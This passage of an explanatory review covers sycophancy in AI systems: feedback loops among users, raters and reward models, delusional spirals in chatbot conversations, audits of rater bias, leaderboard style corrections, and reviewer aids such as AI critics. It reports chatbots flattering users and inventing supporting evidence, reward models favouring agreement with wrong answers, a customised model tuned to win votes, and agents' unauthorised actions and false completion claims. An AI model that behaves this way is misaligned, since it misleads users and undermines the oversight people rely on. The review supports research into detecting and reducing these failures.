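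A new group of 50 people then did the task with the biased classifier. On each trial, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the interaction, an average of 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", and the rate reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that group of faces, so they were doing more than copying it.

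In the human-only version, people who studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53%. When another 50 people worked with those answers, their own rate rose from 50.6% to 51.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. They changed their minds in only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the classifier.

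Part of the difference came from whether participants were told the answers came from an AI or a person. When Glickman and Sharot presented the classifier as another person, participants still picked up its bias, but less strongly. Participants also became somewhat more biased when told that human answers came from an AI.

The researchers never retrained the classifier on the last group's answers, so this is a chain of influence rather than a closed loop. The classifier also did not adapt to anyone's opinion, so the bias people learned from it was not sycophancy. The result still matters for sycophancy because raters who use a model every day could start to share its mistakes, and would then approve of them more often.

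Influence can also improve judgement. In another task, participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced them just as strongly, but they believed it had influenced them less.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a measurably sycophantic language model. On average, its advice made people's choices more alike, and more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence but did not make people's choices diverge. This suggests that a somewhat flattering adviser can still improve decisions if it knows more than the person asking, though the study does not show whether the same is true for politics or personal conflicts.

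Repeated use looks more troubling when people seek personal advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. By the end of one three-week study, people who used a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When participants could choose between response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. If they carried that preference into their ratings, the next model would learn from it.

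*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines this second loop with the first. It extends Ferbach and colleagues' mathematics so that users' tastes move a little each round towards whatever the model now produces. Without real data, the system can settle on any of its possible outputs, depending on which one had a large enough advantage at the start. In an experiment with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, planes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the model's output in 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred cats, the output shifted to cats instead.

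When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the mix stayed nearly even whichever taste users began with. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data always leads to a single outcome, but their condition is extremely conservative. With their experiment's settings, it would be met only if picked outputs made up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. The experiment also provides little evidence about changing tastes, because the simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round.

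### One conversation as a loop

A spiral can also develop between one person and a model that never changes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in line with her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
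2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, which is that vaccines are safe.
3. If it is being impartial, it reports one of them at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

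Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in the direction it points. If she starts undecided, five reports of danger in a row make her 88% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Once reports of danger outnumber reassuring ones by twelve, she is more than 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. As she becomes surer, she voices the belief more often, and a sycophantic chatbot confirms it more often.

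They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, and happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that made things up without regard to the user's opinion also caused spirals, but fewer, so responding to the user's opinion causes spirals beyond those caused by the falsehoods alone.

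The "ideal" user never makes a mistake in reasoning, but she starts from a false premise about the chatbot. The researchers therefore tried two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from making anything up. This reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. When it has two pieces of evidence, at least one is misleading 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would report misleading evidence only 40% of the time.

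The other remedy was to warn the user. She now knew how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and estimated from its replies how often it was being sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, the flattery became obvious and she discounted it. A sycophantic chatbot that told only truths misled the warned user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

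A warned user's remaining risk is small. Bayesian updating implies that, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she will become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when there are so many users, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

Unlike the simulated user, real users can ask a friend or look something up, but they also reason less well than she does. Batista and Griffiths saw real people's confidence grow in a similar way. Knowing about sycophancy may help less in practice than in the simulation. According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose cases made the news, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions continued to spiral.

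In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from real conversations of this kind, collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages and agreed with the researchers' labels 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

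The two sides also appeared to respond to each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to write such messages and to keep going. Moore and colleagues selected people who had come to harm and had no comparison group, so the logs cannot show how often conversations take this course or whether a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented it.

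*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 excerpts from the conversation histories of 18 such users and found that the chatbots still showed behaviour characteristic of delusional spirals.

### Has anyone observed a complete loop?

Nobody appears to have shown the full loop, in which an AI system shifts people's judgement, those people then give different ratings, and the ratings change the next model. The evidence that AI systems shift people's judgement comes from experiments, some of which used commercial models. For retraining, the nearest case is the GPT-4o update, but that was a single round, and training on users' ratings was only one of several changes. For a single conversation, the closest evidence is the chat logs, which record what both sides wrote in a deployed product.

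In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of that full cycle in WildChat, a record of about 840,000 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT.

The finding is suggestive but weak. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers do not know what caused the drops. People who learn the facts may also come to agree, so less variety does not necessarily mean more error.

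Qiu and colleagues also explain in theory how such a loop could mislead everyone. In their model, many users estimate a quantity from their own measurements and an AI's opinion, and the AI forms its opinion from the users' opinions. Each user treats the AI as an independent source and so counts the same evidence twice, because the AI's opinion already includes the user's own. Suppose there are 100 users, the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. If 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, as it is when both weights are slightly above 0.1, the group becomes certain of a wrong value. The theorem does not establish how far that value is from the truth, and it could be quite close.

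### What can damp the loops

Complaints stopped the GPT-4o update within days. But complaints depend on people noticing a change and disliking it, which is less likely if the change is gradual or if most users prefer the flattering version, as they did in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Someone deep in a delusion also has little reason to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them.

Facts from outside the loop are more dependable because they don't rely on anyone getting annoyed. The one-in-six calculation shows how they can work in training, and the accurate algorithm in the dots task shows how they can help users. But the facts need enough weight. In Qiu and colleagues' model, users keep receiving accurate measurements of their own, but above the threshold they still go wrong because the AI's opinion outweighs those measurements.

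A developer can also restart each round from the same early model instead of the latest one. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared these options over four rounds of training on a small language model, with a much larger reward model in place of human raters. Restarting from the original model was the most robust, especially when the developer kept the comparisons from every round. Training that continued from the latest model recovered poorly once it had gone wrong. Wolf and colleagues note that Anthropic restarted this way in its early work on helpful and harmless assistants.

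In that experiment, repetition itself helped. Each round supplied fresh comparisons of the model's latest answers, which corrected errors in the reward model, although the gains shrank after the third round. But Wolf and colleagues treated the simulated rater's preferences as the truth, so their results cannot show what happens when raters share a blind spot. In the Great Wall example, restarting from the original model every round would hold endorsement at 39.1% instead of letting it climb to 76.5%. Endorsement would not return to 30%, because the raters would still prefer the myth in 60% of mixed pairs.

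## Finding reviewer bias in labels and reward models

Restarting training or collecting more comparisons cannot remove a preference that most raters share, so a developer first has to find it. Developers usually check ratings by measuring how often raters agree, but this can miss a shared bias because raters who have the same bias often agree.

Suppose nine raters in ten know that the Great Wall story is a myth and choose the answer that corrects it. Two raters picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The agreement rate is the same if nine in ten believe the myth and choose the answer that endorses it. In the second case, a company that dismisses raters for disagreeing with the majority would dismiss the people who were right.

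Developers also test a reward model on ratings held out of training, but this test has the same weakness. If those ratings favour the myth, a reward model that favours it too will score well. An auditor needs to compare the ratings with something else, such as known answers or the judgements of people who don't share the bias.

### Reading ratings for what they reward

Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's ratings using 23 features chosen in advance, so they could not have found a preference for anything missing from their list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) drew its features from the data instead.

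The researchers first turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few recurring components. The network had 32 components and used about four for a typical pair. For each component, GPT-5 then described what set the answers apart in five pairs where that component was strong, for example "uses emojis". A second model applied each description to new pairs, and the researchers dropped the descriptions that did not match the component.

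Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. These are some of the results from the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
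| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Is definite and unqualified | +8 |

The sustainability result shows why someone has to read the examples. Three-quarters of those annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is unlikely to explain their choices. The answers had mostly brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. But a reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

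Ratings can show whether reviewers prefer a quality only when the two answers differ in it, so Movva and colleagues list how the answers differ before they look at which one reviewers preferred. A developer could make this list before paying for any ratings.

There is some evidence that the features reflect raters' real reasons. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the rest. The researchers also tested whether a feature affected training. Arena voters often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, so they reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its benchmark safety score rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed.

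The method has a serious gap in detecting sycophancy, though. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. They also embedded the answers without the user's message, so the method would pick out an answer that says "you're right" but couldn't distinguish one that repeats the user's mistake from one that makes the same claim unprompted. The features account for only about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so much of what raters reward remains undescribed.

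*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes another method with the same goal. A language model turns a set of ratings into written principles, which AI annotators then evaluate. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including one the other method missed, the Arena voters' dislike of refusals.

### Changing one quality at a time

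Existing ratings can only show which features correlate with winning. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one quality: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the quality, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

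For each of five qualities, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority vote determined the human preference. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models then judged the same pairs. Across all five qualities, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

The design helps to show whether a reward model learned a bias from people or added it. Reward models strongly preferred lists, but they seem to have learned this from people, who mostly preferred lists too. When only one answer in a pair from the models' training data had a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models also favoured jargon, much more than people did. Raters in the training data had favoured it only slightly, by 54.4% to 45.6%, and the people who judged the controlled pairs liked it less than that. The models therefore seem to have exaggerated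 a weak pattern in their training data.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models add, because it counts a reward model as preferring whichever answer scores higher, however small the difference. If jargon raises an answer's score by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 55% of raters will choose that answer, which is close to the share in the training data. But when nothing else differs, the answer with jargon scores higher every time, so the comparison counts the model as always preferring jargon. An auditor should convert each difference in score into a predicted share of raters and compare that with the share who actually chose the answer.

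On the sycophancy pairs, people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. The language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, so developers who replace human raters with AI judges could get more sycophantic labels. Although people and reward models had similar overall rates, they often disagreed on individual pairs. The reward models went against the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, not far below the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

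The sycophantic answers were also very effusive. When a user asked about the benefits of exercise, one answer said they were just as the user's "insightful question" suggested. Sun and Wang found that people distrust agreement that comes with compliments, so these pairs may provide little evidence about an answer that calmly endorses a false belief.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs of answers in which neither had the unwanted quality, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and trained the models on the new pairs. The models' mismatch with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers describe the rise as overcorrection, because the models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did.

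Whether a mismatch between a reward model and human judgments counts as a failure depends on whether people are the right standard. If raters have a blind spot, a reward model that has learned it perfectly will show no mismatch, and one that avoids it will look miscalibrated.

*One Bias After Another* reports tests of reward models against correct answers. The researchers kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. Then they had the user suggest a wrong answer. Three reward models from the Skywork family scored the user's wrong answer above the right one on 24%, 31% and 43% of these questions. A fairly recent model from the Allen Institute for AI did so on 58%, only slightly better than the old DeBERTa model at 63%.

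Most of these models had evidently identified the right answer, but the user's opinion then overrode it. The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret. That model chose the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it, so any extra remark may have disrupted its scores.

In the same study, all the reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Movva and colleagues' results make it plausible that reward models learn this bias from raters, but this test cannot establish its source because nobody showed these pairs to people.

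It did show that a reward model can have the opposite bias after its developer corrects a known one. On school maths problems, the DeBERTa model favoured long answers, as older reward models tend to. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to prevent this, penalised length instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

### Detecting agreement inside the reward model

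Once an auditor has identified a bias, it may be possible to remove it without retraining. In *One Bias After Another*, the researchers ran hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers through a reward model and recorded the internal activity just before it produced a score. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of any new activity, h, that lies along it:

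corrected activity = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the activity extends in the hedging direction. With α = 1, the correction removes that component entirely, so the score depends only on the rest of the activity.

This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and for some models the bias for an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. The best correction strength varied by model. One test measured how well the confidence a reward model favoured matched the answer's correctness. At full strength, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which needed a weaker correction.

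The method could not reduce the reward models' preference for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also reducing their preference for agreeing with right ones or making something else worse. The researchers conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals inside these models. That would make sense if users are often right, because agreement would then be evidence of a good answer.

Papadatos and Freedman had more success with a similar idea. They subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward, using a probe that read the reward model's internal activity to produce the score. They trained the probe on labelled examples from four datasets, two with multiple-choice questions and two with open-ended ones. They scaled the penalty so that it varied three-quarters as much as the reward across answers to the same prompt.

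To measure the effect, the researchers asked for feedback on 300 poems under three conditions: with no opinion from the user, with "I really like the poem", and with "I really dislike the poem". They counted how often each opinion made the feedback more positive than it was without one. Their measure of sycophancy was the gap between the two counts, which the penalty narrowed.

The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. A poem has no correct verdict, so a penalty that discouraged all agreement would look like a success. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with general performance for later work. They also warn that probes can be brittle, and when Wen and colleagues used one to try to detect misleading programs, it did little better than guessing.

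A more basic drawback of probes is that they cannot reveal new biases. A probe learns to recognise sycophancy from examples that someone has to supply, so it can measure only a bias the auditor already suspects.

### Adjusting public votes for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. Many developers care about their position in the ranking, so these votes influence which models people adopt, even when nobody trains a model on the votes.

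In 2024 the site began to correct for style. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with one strength score for each model. They added terms for differences in style:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

The regression estimates γ, the weight of each style feature, from the votes. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is divided by the total, so answers of 600 and 200 words differ by 400/800, or 0.5. If γ for length is 0.8, the longer answer gains 0.4, enough to win 60% of votes between equally strong models. If a wordy model wins 60% of such contests, the two models rank equally after the adjustment.

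Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues point out that the analysis is observational. Some answers are longer because they contain more careful reasoning, and the correction takes credit away from those answers too.

#### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, but the version ranked there was not the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests for inspection and added the public version to the ranking. That version came about 32nd, according to a post cited in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain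 Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Style control corrected for only a small part of this. With it switched on, the customised version dropped from second to fifth, as The Decoder's *Meta’s Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports, but stayed far above the public version. The two versions may have differed in ability as well as manner, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to manner alone. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public model 15th on a capability index of the 101 models it tracked at the time.

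Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a broader correction the site tried later, which also covered emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the customised Maverick fell when the ranking took tone into account. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat both neutral and mildly negative ones, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

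#### What Arena corrects for now

Arena's text ranking used style control by default in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control on a competing leaderboard. The correction does not suit every task. In August 2025, Arena returned to unadjusted scores by default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

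Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of ordinary chats into contests between two models, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* also records two biases in the resulting votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases in May. Since September 2025, it has also discarded votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, which removes careless voters but not a bias that most voters share.

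Other changes make a repeat of the Maverick episode less likely or reduce the reliance on votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the ranking to models that are generally available to the public. For AI agents, the site now ranks models partly by behaviour, such as whether users have to ask again. An index launched in October 2026 counts agents' unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have completed work.

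But none of the corrections accounts for agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters favoured agreement even on invalid moral claims, and a calm, short answer can agree as easily as a long one full of emojis. The corrections also adjust the ranking, not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes gets the original biases. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has used reward models built from millions of votes to rank other models since July 2026. These reward models could inherit any bias that their training does not remove.

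### Auditing the conditions raters work in

All of these methods examine answers and people's choices between them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes also examining raters' working conditions. Paid raters may spend part of their time labelling violent or distressing material. The hypothesis is that sustained strain changes what they reward, for instance by making an immediately comforting answer more attractive than a measured one.

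Suppose rested raters choose the comforting answer half the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the comforting answer wins 58% of comparisons, and a reward model will score it about 0.32 points higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not change this gap. If raters also become strained at the same times, their judgements are less independent, and each extra label adds less information than it seems to.

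Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions, a set of measures for emotional style and a plan for a pilot study, but no results yet. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. Existing datasets seldom record what raters had seen beforehand or how long they had been working, and only companies have the data needed to test some of the predictions.

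Their plan includes analysing the style of publicly available models. This could show that a model is unusually quick to comfort people, but that style could have many other causes, including imitation of sample answers. To show that the raters' condition caused it, a researcher would have to vary that condition, for example by randomly assigning people to rate answers before or after a session of distressing work.

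### A worked audit

A developer could combine these ideas in one audit, starting with several hundred questions that have known answers, including some that people often get wrong. For each question, staff write a correct answer and a false one of similar length, tone and confidence. They mix the pairs into raters' ordinary work, because raters who recognise a test may take more care. They also keep the pairs out of the training data, because otherwise the model may improve only on the test questions.

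Each question has three versions, in which the user states the false belief, states the true one, or gives no opinion. The same two answers appear in every version, so neither can begin with "you're right". Each rater sees only one version. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| What the user says | Raters who choose the false answer |
|---|---|
| States the false belief | 45% |
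| Gives no opinion | 30% |
| States the true belief | 20% |

The middle row measures how often raters make mistakes through ignorance or haste when the user gives no opinion. The rise to 45% is the effect of the user's false belief. If all three rows showed 45%, the user's opinion would make no difference, and the raters would need better information. The version with the true belief is also needed because a reviewer who rejected everything users said would score perfectly on the false beliefs.

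#### Users against independent raters

The next comparison needs people who hold the false beliefs themselves. Staff can identify them with a questionnaire a few days earlier, then have them ask the chatbot the question in their own words and choose between the two answers. Independent raters complete the same questionnaire before judging the same conversations.

Suppose the false answer is chosen 20% of the time by independent raters who know the truth, 60% by independent raters who share the false belief, and 75% by the users. The increase from 20% to 60% is the effect of holding the belief, and the increase from 60% to 75% is the effect of having stated it to the chatbot. Using independent raters would remove only the second, smaller effect. Comparing the three groups would also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who rate answers to their own prompts.

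The developer then scores the same pairs with the reward model and converts the scores into predicted choices. If raters choose the false answer 45% of the time and the reward model predicts 45%, it has reproduced their bias. If it predicts 60%, it has added to their bias, and better raters alone will not solve the problem. With enough raters per pair, the developer could also compare the reward tilt with people's choices, which Shapira and colleagues' experiment did not measure.

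#### False approval across model versions

The last part follows the model over time. Each new version writes its own answers to the questions, and reviewers judge whether each answer is correct, with the time and tools they normally have. The developer tracks accuracy together with the false approval rate, because either can mislead alone. If version 1 is right 70% of the time and reviewers approve 30% of its mistakes, they accept a wrong answer in 9% of cases. If version 2 is right 80% of the time but reviewers approve half of its mistakes, that figure rises to 10%, even though the model is more accurate.

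The false approval rate can rise even if training has not made mistakes more convincing. A better model stops making mistakes on easy questions, so those that remain are on harder questions, where reviewers would struggle anyway. Comparing the rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training removes much of this effect.

The reviewers may also have changed. Staff can check by showing some of version 1's mistakes in every round to reviewers who have not seen them before. If approval of those mistakes rises too, reviewers have become easier to convince, perhaps through using the model. If approval rises only for the new version's mistakes, the mistakes have become harder to spot. Staff could also record when each item appeared in a shift and what the reviewer had worked on before it, which would provide preliminary evidence on the rater-state hypothesis with little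 extra work.

Most of the work is in finding enough mistakes. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in false approval from 30% to 40%, the developer needs about 350 answers from each version that have been independently judged to be wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time must answer about 1,750 questions to produce that many. One that is right 95% of the time must answer about 7,000, so the audit takes more work as models improve.

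### Blind spots that nobody suspects

Such an audit can find only the kinds of mistake its questions cover, and the people who write the questions may share the raters' blind spots. If staff had planted test clips for the simulated robot hand but watched them through the same camera, they would have labelled a hand that was merely between the camera and an object as a successful grasp. The raters would have given the same label and scored very well on the audit.

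Extracting features from the data, as Movva and colleagues do, comes closest to finding a bias that nobody has named, but someone still has to read the list of features and recognise a fault. They recognised the Arena voters' dislike of refusals as a fault because they already thought that refusing a toxic request was right, and a reader who shared the voters' view would have seen nothing wrong.

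Researchers sometimes discover a new bias by measuring something that nobody had thought to measure. *One Bias After Another* reports that reward models give slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembles the writing of particular language models, a bias that a rater reading one answer at a time could not see. The effect usually accounts for about 1% of the variation in how reward models rank answers, but it reaches 4 to 16% for some pairings of a reward model and a language model.

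Auditors can rely less on their own judgement by including questions that later events will answer, such as whether a forecast comes true or a repaired program keeps running. Nobody knows the answers when the reviewers give their verdicts, so the answer key can't contain a mistake that the auditor shares with the reviewers. This works only for claims that events can settle, and events may never show whether advice about a quarrel with a sister was right.

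## Helping reviewers catch errors that look right

An audit may show that raters approve half of a certain kind of mistake, but to stop them from doing so, a developer has to change how people review answers. Researchers have tried slowing reviewers down, giving them explanations or sources, and having other AI models criticise answers or argue about them. Some of these changes help reviewers catch errors they used to miss, while others only change which errors they miss. For example, a reviewer who comes to rely on an AI critic will miss whatever the critic misses.

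### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

The easiest remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such techniques to medicine and aviation, where checklists and required pauses interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such techniques on 199 people.

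Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some designs showed the advice immediately, while the three "forcing" designs required participants to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice.

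When the advice about which ingredient to remove was wrong, people who saw it right away followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, people followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI advice chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

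Across all meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). Since the advice was right three-quarters of the time, these figures imply that accuracy on the meals with good advice fell from about 72% to 67%. That difference may be chance, but we would expect it if people became warier of all advice instead of better at spotting bad advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation between liking or trusting a design more and doing worse when its advice was wrong. The average difference in liking could be due to chance (3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs, 3.78 for immediate advice), although people found the forcing designs more complex. A company that chose reviewing software by asking reviewers which version they liked might still reject the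 better one.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer helps only if the reviewer's own answer is better. If both are wrong in the same way, the AI's answer seems to confirm the reviewer's mistake. There is some evidence that even experts favour advice that confirms their first judgement.

A developer can also hide the user's opinion from raters. In the invented audit above, this could cut the share of raters who choose the false answer from 45% to 30% at best. Staff would have to remove phrases like "you're right" from the answers. Raters who can't see what the user said may also be unable to tell whether an answer addresses it.

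### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help reviewers by giving them reasons they can check. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. Three others also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false.

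The verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims ChatGPT got right and the claims it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
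| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did, and people spent one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people accepted its verdict 65% of the time and would have done better without it.

Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this false approval. Their accuracy rose 21 points on claims where the single explanation would have been wrong but fell 14 points where it would have been right, so showing both sides would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than 40% of the time. A developer might accept lower overall accuracy if approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

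One claim stated that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, with 2,326. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated this, while its opposing argument correctly ranked him fifth. A reader with only these two arguments can't tell which rank is right. In other cases, ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both arguments, and people took that as a clue. A stronger model would probably remove this clue by arguing the wrong side more competently.

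Sources are the safer aid because they can contradict the AI. But they have to contain the evidence, and the ten passages included everything needed for only 81.5% of the claims. People who had both the passages and a wrong explanation also did worse than people who had only the passages (43% versus 54%). With 16 people in each group, that gap is uncertain, but it suggests a persuasive summary can distract people from evidence in front of them.

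Extra time alone seems to do little. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the time people spent on a claim barely correlated with their accuracy, though harder claims probably took longer. In a study of experienced programmers, participants missed many bugs even though they spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it.

### AI critics

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in other models' answers, mostly in code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and recorded what it was. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about one real fault, they could tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings using ordinary RLHF.

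Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the programmers' shorter reviews and gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so in only 6% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a critique that was wrong.

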